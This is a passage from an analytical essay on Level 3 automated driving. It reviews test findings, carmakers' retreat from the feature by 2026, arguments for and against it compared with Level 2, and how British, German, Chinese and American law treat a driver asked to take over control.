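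|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Japan, 2021 | Germany, 2022; California and Nevada, from 2023 | Germany, 2024 |
| Cars | Legend | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series |
| Speed | Starts below about 30 km/h, runs to about 50 | Up to 60 km/h; a later version reaches 95 | Up to 60 km/h |
| Roads | Divided highways | Mapped, divided highways | Mapped, divided highways |
| If nobody responds | Moves to the outer lane or shoulder, if there is one, and stops | Stops in its lane and contacts emergency services | Stops in its lane |

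The entry for the Mercedes-Benz stop applies to the 60 km/h version. Van der Ploeg and colleagues mention the 95 km/h version, which Regulation 157 would require to be able to change lanes while stopping. They could not obtain one for their tests and used a BMW instead.

The BMW's manual lists 34 conditions for using Personal Pilot. There must be a traffic queue, with a vehicle ahead and others in the adjacent lanes. The outside temperature must not be too low. The driver must sit upright and may not wear gloves, the steering wheel may not have a cover, and the tyres must be a type BMW recommends. Any folding towing hitch must be folded away. Each condition may be reasonable by itself, but together they leave an owner with little idea of when the feature will be available.

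The feature can also become unavailable within seconds, as it did in the test by van der Ploeg and colleagues in which the accelerator did not respond. As the traffic ahead pulled away, the driver said, "okay, now we are a hazard on the road".

The manual was part of the difficulty. The car had eight functions or modes, from no assistance to Level 3, and the team could not tell from the manual which one would be active after Personal Pilot ended, so they had to find out by driving. Hands-free Level 2 driving starts when the display shows that the mode is ready and the driver lets go of the wheel, but the team had understood from the manual that it would start automatically when conditions were right. An owner who made the same mistake might let go before the mode was ready, and the car might then drift.

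The team was trying out a method of finding such problems, using one car and a few drivers, and did not calculate how often any of the problems would cause a crash. The tests are good evidence that a system can comply with Regulation 157 and still confuse a careful driver, but they cannot show that the BMW is dangerous.

The crash record does not show that these systems are safe either. Hua and colleagues found no crashes involving Drive Pilot or Personal Pilot in American federal data up to 13 June 2025. But BMW sold Personal Pilot only in Germany, so the absence of American crashes is not evidence that it is safe, and Mercedes-Benz had approval for Drive Pilot in only two states. Hua and colleagues conclude that little is known about how safe Level 3 systems are in real use.

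Level 3 cars have almost certainly not driven far enough to show an effect on safety. Even if 10,000 owners each used the feature for 50 hours a year at an average of 30 km/h, together they would cover only 15 million kilometres a year. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 130 million kilometres across all American roads. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower, the Level 3 fleet would have to drive about 390 million kilometres without a fatal crash, which would take 26 years. Motorway traffic jams presumably have fewer deaths per kilometre than roads in general, so a comparison with human drivers in the same conditions would take even longer. Researchers could learn sooner from minor crashes and unanswered takeover requests if makers published data on them.

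### Where carmakers stood in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz had the most experience of selling Level 3 in more than one market, and its retreat is the most informative. The company's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, admitted in November that Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, had limited practical use, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. He said that being first with a technology does not mean that it meets customers' needs. The feature cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States, and demand was low. The S-Class introduced in January 2026 and the revised EQS do not include it.

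The company plans to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. It is testing S-Class prototypes as robotaxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese company Momenta, and does not expect to mass-produce Level 4 cars until after 2030. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian car site, describes the change as a pause in Level 3 and also puts the next step after 2030.

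Until then, customers get a Level 2 system, which Salisbury (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz unveils hands-free driving*, reports is coming to Germany and the United States. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, describes using it to travel from one address to another in San Francisco, though the driver still had to watch the road. Selected owners in California were due to get it in December 2026, and the rest of the United States in spring 2027.

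Other makers have paused Level 3 too. Bazilinskyy and colleagues attribute the pauses to limited demand, expensive hardware and narrow operating conditions, and note that at least some may be temporary. Google and Ford gave a different reason. Makers that tried Level 3 paused it because too few people wanted it in the form they could offer, and no one has shown that their customers were crashing.

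Meanwhile some American and Chinese companies are moving towards Level 3. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large electric car, and Ford, which once rejected Level 3, plans its own for the same year. In China, Hua and colleagues list nine brands that had announced licences to test Level 3 cars on public roads, including BYD, BMW and Mercedes-Benz. In December 2025 the Chinese industry ministry approved the first two models, a Deepal and an Arcfox, each on particular roads in one city. The Deepal is limited to 50 km/h in traffic jams and the Arcfox to 80 km/h.

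### The case for keeping Level 3

Defenders of Level 3 can start with its narrow conditions. The handover experiments worry people mostly because of what might happen at high speed, and there is less danger when a car is crawling behind another on a road without pedestrians. From 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 35 metres, and the drivers behind are also moving slowly, so an unanswered request to take over is much less likely to end in a serious crash.

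This is a good argument for the systems that carmakers have sold, but the same limits made those systems hard to sell. A feature that works only in traffic jams has to return control to the driver whenever the jam clears. If engineers let it work in more conditions, it becomes more useful and interrupts less often, but the handovers happen at higher speed to a driver who has had less practice. A maker can avoid this trade-off by building a car that reliably reaches the shoulder on its own, but that involves much of the work of building a Level 4 car.

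Level 3 also gives drivers relief that Level 2 does not, because someone who can legally answer emails in a tedious jam gets that time back. How much this is worth depends on how often she can use it. If she spends half an hour in suitable jams on 220 days a year, the American subscription costs about $23 per hour of use, and some people's time is worth that. If rain, cold or a gap in the traffic keeps switching the feature off, each hour costs more and is less restful. The Dutch driving assessors who tried a simulated Level 3 system in real jams mostly kept watching the road anyway.

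Another argument for Level 3 is that companies learn by taking steps. To sell Level 3 cars, makers have had to build cars that monitor their drivers, record who was driving and stop themselves, and regulators have gained experience of approving such cars. A maker of dual-mode vehicles needs most of this. But some of the work on Level 3 goes into getting a distracted person back to the wheel in 10 seconds, which a Level 4 car does not need to do, and Waymo reached Level 4 without ever selling a Level 3 car. The strongest version of the argument is that a carmaker can earn money from Level 3 while it works on Level 4. That depends on people buying Level 3 cars, and few have done so far.

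Level 3 should also cost less than Level 4, because the maker can leave the hardest cases to the driver. Regulation 157 has reduced the saving by requiring an automatic stop, but a car that travels at 60 km/h and may stop in its lane still needs less equipment than one that travels at 130 km/h and must always find somewhere safe to stop. Even this hardware proved difficult for Mercedes-Benz to sell. Cost is a reason to prefer Level 3 to a dual-mode vehicle, but Level 2 is cheaper than either.

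### What buyers use if they cannot have Level 3

Advocates of skipping Level 3 compare it with a car that needs no human fallback, which a private buyer in 2026 can rarely choose. The alternative on sale is nearly always Level 2, which the United Nations regulates separately as driver control assistance. Hua and colleagues cite market figures of 11.2 million Level 2 cars sold worldwide in 2020 and about 2 million hands-off ones in 2023. If skipping Level 3 sends its would-be buyers to Level 2, they will have to supervise the car while it drives, which Google's volunteers could not be trusted to do.

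The BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues tested has both Level 2 and Level 3 modes, so it shows what a buyer would lose without Level 3. Its Level 2 mode builds on a distance control function that, according to the manual, does not slow down for pedestrians or crossing traffic and may not detect motorcycles. The car has separate emergency braking, which may still help. Regulators approve the same car's Level 3 mode only if, when driving at up to 60 km/h, it avoids hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. At Level 2, the driver has to watch constantly for hazards that the system doesn't handle.

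There is plenty of evidence that drivers do this imperfectly. Van der Ploeg and colleagues review three on-road studies of Tesla's Level 2 system. In one, the researcher Mica Endsley drove a Model S for six months and found that confusion about the mode was the most frequent problem. The automation lever was just below the indicator lever, so the car sometimes sped up when Endsley meant to change lanes. Banks and others (2018) observed frequent mistakes even among alert drivers who wanted to stay in control. In Wilson and others (2020), participants thought the car was steering when it was not, and often realised only when a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected. None of these mistakes led to a dangerous situation, but all the drivers either knew they were taking part in research or were conducting it themselves.

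The crash evidence on Level 2 is no more reassuring. In 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. People had driven enormous distances with the system on, so that count alone doesn't show how high the crash rate was. The same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Level 2 may well be no more dangerous than driving by hand, but its makers cannot show a safety benefit that would justify preferring it to Level 3.

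Whether a driver in a traffic jam is safer at Level 2 or Level 3 depends on whether she actually watches the road at Level 2. If she does, Level 2 may be safer, because both she and the car are watching. If she would look at her phone at either level, she is better off at Level 3, which is designed for drivers who do that. A camera can make drivers more attentive at Level 2. The BMW's hands-free Level 2 mode, for example, works only while its camera detects that the driver is looking at the traffic. A stricter camera makes the system safer but gives drivers less reason to pay for it, as Ford's engineers discovered when their test car kept giving them warnings.

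The objection is therefore strong, but it supports less than its defenders would like. Level 3 as sold does not replace Level 2, because the owner of a BMW with both will use Personal Pilot in the jam and Level 2 on the open road. If the commuter spends 15 minutes of an hour's drive in a jam, Level 3 can spare her a quarter of the supervising, during the slowest part of the trip. She still has to watch the road for the other 45 minutes, when she is travelling at the speeds where an unnoticed stationary lorry is most likely to kill her. She also has one more mode to keep track of. A Level 3 system would have to work at full motorway speed to take over most of the supervising, and the case for Level 3 in narrow conditions does not cover such a system.

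Advocates of dual-mode vehicles can reply that, to be consistent, they oppose Level 2 too. They would then have to ask carmakers to give up a popular product that millions of people already own, and ask drivers to steer by hand until Level 4 arrives, which Mercedes-Benz expects to happen after 2030. Dropping only Level 3 is easier for carmakers, but their customers have to watch the road in traffic jams again.

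## How the law treats a driver who may be called back

A legislature that thinks it unfair to blame drivers on standby can protect them without banning Level 3. It can let them look away from the road and hold someone else responsible for the driving until they have had a fair chance to take over. Britain has passed such a law, though nobody can benefit from it yet. Drivers on standby have weaker or less certain protection in Germany, China and the United States.

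### A bright line instead of a ban

In 2017 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee warned that drivers who relied on automation might be slow to take back control in an emergency, and thought the risks of Level 3 might prove too great to tolerate. The same year, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry drew up 20 rules for automated driving. Under one of them, engineers should design cars so that abrupt emergency handovers are practically never necessary. A Level 3 car could comply by handling emergencies itself and otherwise giving its driver ample notice.

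In their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that propose law reform in Britain, recommended a single legal line between driver assistance and self-driving. Many of those they consulted had asked for one, citing research on how badly people monitor a machine. The Law Commissions reasoned that a person either pays attention or does not, even though engineers may see automation as a continuum. Once a maker has told drivers that they may look away, the law cannot hold them accountable for failing to notice something.

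Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car counts as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A person may still have to answer a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the Act).

This line does not match any SAE level. It is stricter than Level 3, at which the person must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. The Law Commissions thought this was too much to expect. Tyre blow-outs were involved in crashes that killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, and even drivers who are paying attention tend to panic and brake hard. The Law Commissions also had "grave reservations" about similar duties elsewhere. French law requires a driver on standby to make way for emergency vehicles and obey police officers, which is difficult for someone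 who is deaf or listening to loud music. The Law Commissions suspected that lists of such duties would consist of things the car cannot do, whether or not an inattentive person can do them.

The British standard for self-driving cars is also less strict than Level 4. A substantial minority of those consulted wanted to call a car self-driving only if it could stop safely outside a live lane when the driver didn't respond to a request to take over. The Law Commissions rejected this requirement, partly because some British motorways have no hard shoulder and partly because it might delay the technology too long. Their minimum was a controlled stop in the lane with the hazard lights flashing.

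Dual-mode vehicles are lawful under the same Act, which distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" from those that do not. The Law Commissions recommended that a licensed operator oversee every journey without a user-in-charge, even in a privately owned car, and the Act lets ministers set up the licensing. The commuter could sleep on the motorway, but she would probably need a contract with a company that watches for problems.

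### What the car must do before it hands over

The user-in-charge is the British version of the driver on standby: someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so, while an authorised feature drives. When the car calls on her to take over, a "transition period" begins. The Act obliges the government to set requirements that ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

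- anyone who might legally be in charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand
- the period is long enough for her to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally until the period ends
- the car alerts her again when it ends
- the car deals safely with the situation if she has not taken over.

The first requirement addresses a problem the Law Commissions had raised. About one in six people in Britain has some hearing loss, which does not stop them driving an ordinary car, so a car that relied on a chime would exclude people who already have a licence. The Commissions recommended adding vibration.

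The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a driver must be given to take back control. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, published in December 2025, describes the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 as an international benchmark and asks whether Britain should set its own minimum. Some respondents to the Law Commissions doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car with so little notice. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested basing the time on what drivers are allowed to do, since a driver watching a film needs longer to take over than one eating a sandwich.

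The Law Commissions preferred to make each company justify its own figure. They wanted the company's safety case to include data on how likely users are to miss a takeover request. Regulators would then have an estimate of the failure rate, which the published experiments are too small to provide.

### What the user-in-charge answers for

While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence for how it drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the regulator takes it up with the "authorised self-driving entity", the company that is responsible for the car's continued safety. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive. According to the UK government, she must hold a licence, stay awake and sober, remain in the driver's seat and not use her phone, though she may use a built-in screen that switches off when the car calls her back to driving. She also remains responsible for things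 unrelated to steering or braking, such as insurance, tolls, children's seat belts and how she has loaded the car.

She keeps these duties even if she climbs into the back. Under the Act, she remains the user-in-charge until someone else takes her place or takes control of the car, or the feature is switched off. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make the feature work when it should not. The Law Commissions gave the example of someone blowing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that the car would drive itself in freezing weather.

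When the transition period runs out, the driver becomes legally responsible for what the car does, even if she has not touched the controls.

| Stage | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| Before the takeover request | The company |
| After the request, while the transition period is running | The company |
| After the period, if she has not responded | The user-in-charge, unless the car fails to deal safely with her silence |
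| After she takes over, at any time | The user-in-charge, now an ordinary driver, with some protection for trouble that the car caused |

Oddly, the rule in the third row leaves the person in the car more exposed to prosecution when a hazardous but approved design works as intended than when it fails. Suppose regulators approve a car that stops in a live lane when nobody responds. If it does this on a motorway, the Law Commissions accept that the person in it may have committed the offence of stopping there unnecessarily. If it fails to make the stop its authorisation requires, she can keep her immunity. The Law Commissions defend the rule as an incentive to respond, and expect it to matter less as cars become able to park themselves safely.

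No incentive can make a driver respond during a heart attack. The criminal law usually excuses a driver who suffers an unforeseeable medical emergency, but in England it may do so by classing them as legally insane. The Law Commissions contrast two diabetic drivers. One had taken insulin without eating and could plead automatism, meaning that his actions were involuntary. The other had failed to take his insulin and had to plead insanity, because the courts treated the disease itself as an internal cause. The Commissions wanted a general reform in England and a specific defence in Scotland for drivers who fall ill and cannot respond to a request to take over.

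They also considered a user who takes over after the car has made a mistake. In their example, the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user takes the wheel while it is still facing the oncoming traffic. They first proposed to excuse her only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". After objections that a person looking up from a screen cannot match one who has been driving all along, they changed the test to whether her driving fell below the standard reasonably expected in the circumstances.

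The Act adopts the gentler standard but requires the offence to result from something the car did while the driver was the user-in-charge. The one-way street case clearly qualifies. The Act may not protect a driver who takes over from a car that has done nothing wrong and then hits a van because she has not yet looked to her left. The Law Commissions' version would have covered any driving offence immediately after a handover. The government's call for evidence adds to the confusion by summarising the Act in terms of what careful driving "could not have avoided", which is close to the test that the Law Commissions abandoned. A court would apply the Act itself, so a driver who relies on the summary could be misled.

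### The British scheme is not yet in force

No British driver has this immunity yet, because it applies only in an authorised car, and the government cannot authorise one until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament in June that the statement would come before it in 2027. The draft would require automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027.

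An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes insurers pay directly for crashes that a car causes while driving itself, if the government has listed the model. In May 2026, the official page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* still listed no models.

Other parts of the 2024 Act have moved faster. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the rules for permits to run driverless passenger services took effect in May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it. This should help buyers tell whether a car counts as self-driving. Driverless taxis were not yet carrying the public in London in October, when the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous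 transport in London?* (2026) described several companies as still testing. Britain may therefore have taxis with nobody at the wheel before it has a private car whose driver may legally look away.

### Germany, China and the United States

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system drives. They must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive, and take over when the car signals them to or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The Law Commissions report that road signs and bad weather came up as examples when the upper house of the German parliament considered the change. They point out that someone who is not concentrating is unlikely to notice a sign, let alone that the car is not responding to it. The law does require the system to leave a "sufficient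 time buffer" before it returns control, in the spirit of the ethics commission's rule.

Under German law, the car's owner is the first person liable for compensation, even without having done anything wrong, and must carry insurance. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, contrast this focus on the owner and driver with the English focus on the insurer. The victim gets paid under either system, but recovering the money from the manufacturer afterwards is harder. Pütz, Murphy and colleagues, in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, found several barriers in Germany that keep the costs with the owner.

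A driver in China is worse off, according to Bridging News, a Chongqing news site that explained the rules when the country approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. The traffic rules in the pilot programmes draw mainly on Shenzhen's. If someone is in the driver's seat and the car is responsible for the crash, that person must compensate the victim, then try to recover the money from the maker or seller by proving a defect. Most of the evidence is on the maker's computers. If the maker reports that its data look normal and does not release what the sensors recorded, the driver may be unable to prove a defect.

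Bridging News concludes that, in practice, a driver in China should keep watching the road. The technical standards already require her to resume driving immediately after a request. A rule that also makes her liable for whatever she fails to prevent in effect gives her the job of a Level 2 driver.

American drivers face a different difficulty because nobody can tell them in advance when they would be liable for a crash. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman ask whether the person in a Level 3 car could be liable for a crash immediately after a takeover request, or only for one that happens after a grace period, such as the 10 seconds in the UN regulation, which no American state had adopted. They also ask what should happen if a reasonable driver could not have taken control within 10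 seconds because the car had already put her in a hopeless position.

Widen and Koopman, in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose a state law to settle such questions. It would sort driving into four modes (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and set when responsibility passes from the computer to the person. It would also define when the person in the car has been contributorily negligent, meaning careless in a way that helped cause the harm. Without such limits, they argue, a company could use the mix of human and machine actions to avoid liability, and victims would go uncompensated for driving that a court would call negligent in a human. They expect that the courts, left to settle the matter, would take a long time and reach different answers in different states.

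A grace period is easy to understand, and it removes the worst injustice, blaming somebody for the first few seconds. But no fixed period suits every handover. Widen and Koopman's question about hopeless positions suggests treating the period as a minimum and still asking afterwards whether a reasonable person could have coped.

### A crash four seconds after the request

Suppose the commuter is answering emails on the car's built-in screen at 110 km/h when the car detects unmapped roadworks and issues a takeover request. The system keeps driving, as it should, but miscalculates the position of a maintenance van at the edge of the lane. Four seconds and 122 metres after the request, the car clips the van and injures a worker. By then the commuter has looked up but not yet touched the wheel. The British entry in the table assumes that the 2024 Act is fully in force, that the car is authorised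 and that its transition period is 10 seconds.

| | Who compensates the worker first | Could she be held responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Her insurer, without anyone having to prove fault | Not for the way the car drove |
| Germany | The owner's insurer | Possibly, if she ignored obvious circumstances or was too slow to respond |
| China, under the pilot rules | The commuter, who may then claim against the maker or seller | She must pay even if the car was defective |
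| United States, without a special law | Depends on the state and on whom the court finds at fault | Unsettled |
| United States, with a 10-second grace period | Presumably the maker, if its system drove negligently | Not for failing to take over within four seconds |

In Germany, the outcome would depend largely on the roadworks signs. If the car passed a large one a few seconds before the request, a lawyer could argue that the sign was an obvious circumstance. The commuter would reply that the law had allowed her to look away, and a court would have to decide how ready to perceive a driver should be while reading emails.

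If she instead grabs the wheel after three seconds, swerves and hits the van herself, in Britain she becomes the driver at that moment and loses the complete immunity she would have had by sitting still. She is then protected only if the crash resulted from something the car did earlier and she drove as well as one could reasonably expect in the circumstances. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had urged the Law Commissions not to discourage people from correcting the car's errors, but the Act does discourage them to some extent. A well-advised user-in-charge who saw the van coming would have a legal reason not to intervene. Few people will be thinking about section 47 at that moment, but it is unfortunate that the law gives more protection to someone who does nothing.

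In the original version, she must also prove that she has the immunity, which under the Act means showing that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not expired. The car's records should make this easy, but the Law Commissions warned in 2022 that the rules required cars to record only the collisions they detected, without specifying which ones they had to detect. A car would probably detect hitting a van but might not detect hitting a pedestrian. The records would then give an exact time for the takeover request but none for the crash, so nobody could establish whether the interval was four seconds or fourteen.

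A maker can also offer to pay for crashes before any law requires it to. Volvo's promise to take responsibility for any crash caused by its self-driving cars would cover the first version of this crash. In the second version, Volvo and the commuter's insurer could argue at length about whether the car or the swerve caused it. Even if the company paid her damages, she could still be prosecuted, and any penalty points or sentence would be hers.

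### Who pays and who is to blame

The British scheme reaches the morally right result for the crash at four seconds. The commuter had no real chance to prevent it, and the law would neither punish her nor make the worker wait for compensation while others argued about fault. Critics who object that Level 3 makes the standby driver a moral crumple zone should count this as a substantial improvement in how courts treat her, though the public may still blame her.

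The answer is less satisfactory at eleven seconds, when the driver is legally responsible for the car but may still be working out why it called her back. The law needs some boundary so that people know their legal duties beforehand, and a longer transition period would be fairer, but no fixed period can determine whether she deserves blame.

Excusing the driver also does not show that anyone else is to blame. An insurer may pay for a crash it did nothing to cause. Pütz and colleagues found that recovering the money from the maker is difficult in Germany, and when an insurer cannot recover it, drivers pay through their premiums. The maker then has little financial reason to improve the handover, and even a smoothly run compensation scheme can keep paying for the same preventable crash. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* treats forward-looking responsibility, the duty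 to prevent harm, as at least as important as detailed liability rules.

British law also goes some way towards making people at the company responsible. The regulator can suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if the car breaks the requirements or commits a traffic infraction. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also allows the government to require each company to name an individual, with that person's consent, who is responsible for the information it provides. The Law Commissions wanted criminal penalties for hiding or misstating safety information, including for senior managers. Someone who has to support the claim that 10 seconds is enough with data on how many drivers fail to respond is likely to understand the handover and to know that others may hold them to account for it, as the tracing condition requires.

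However, that person is responsible only for the truth of the information, not for the crash. Suppose the company honestly reports that 2 per cent of drivers miss the request, the regulator accepts the figure, and a worker is hurt in one of those cases. The driver had four seconds' notice and may have done her best. If anyone is responsible, it is the officials and ministers who decided that the risk was acceptable. The Law Commissions left that decision to the government because they regarded it as a political judgement. Ministers, unlike the driver, can at least explain the decision and reverse it.
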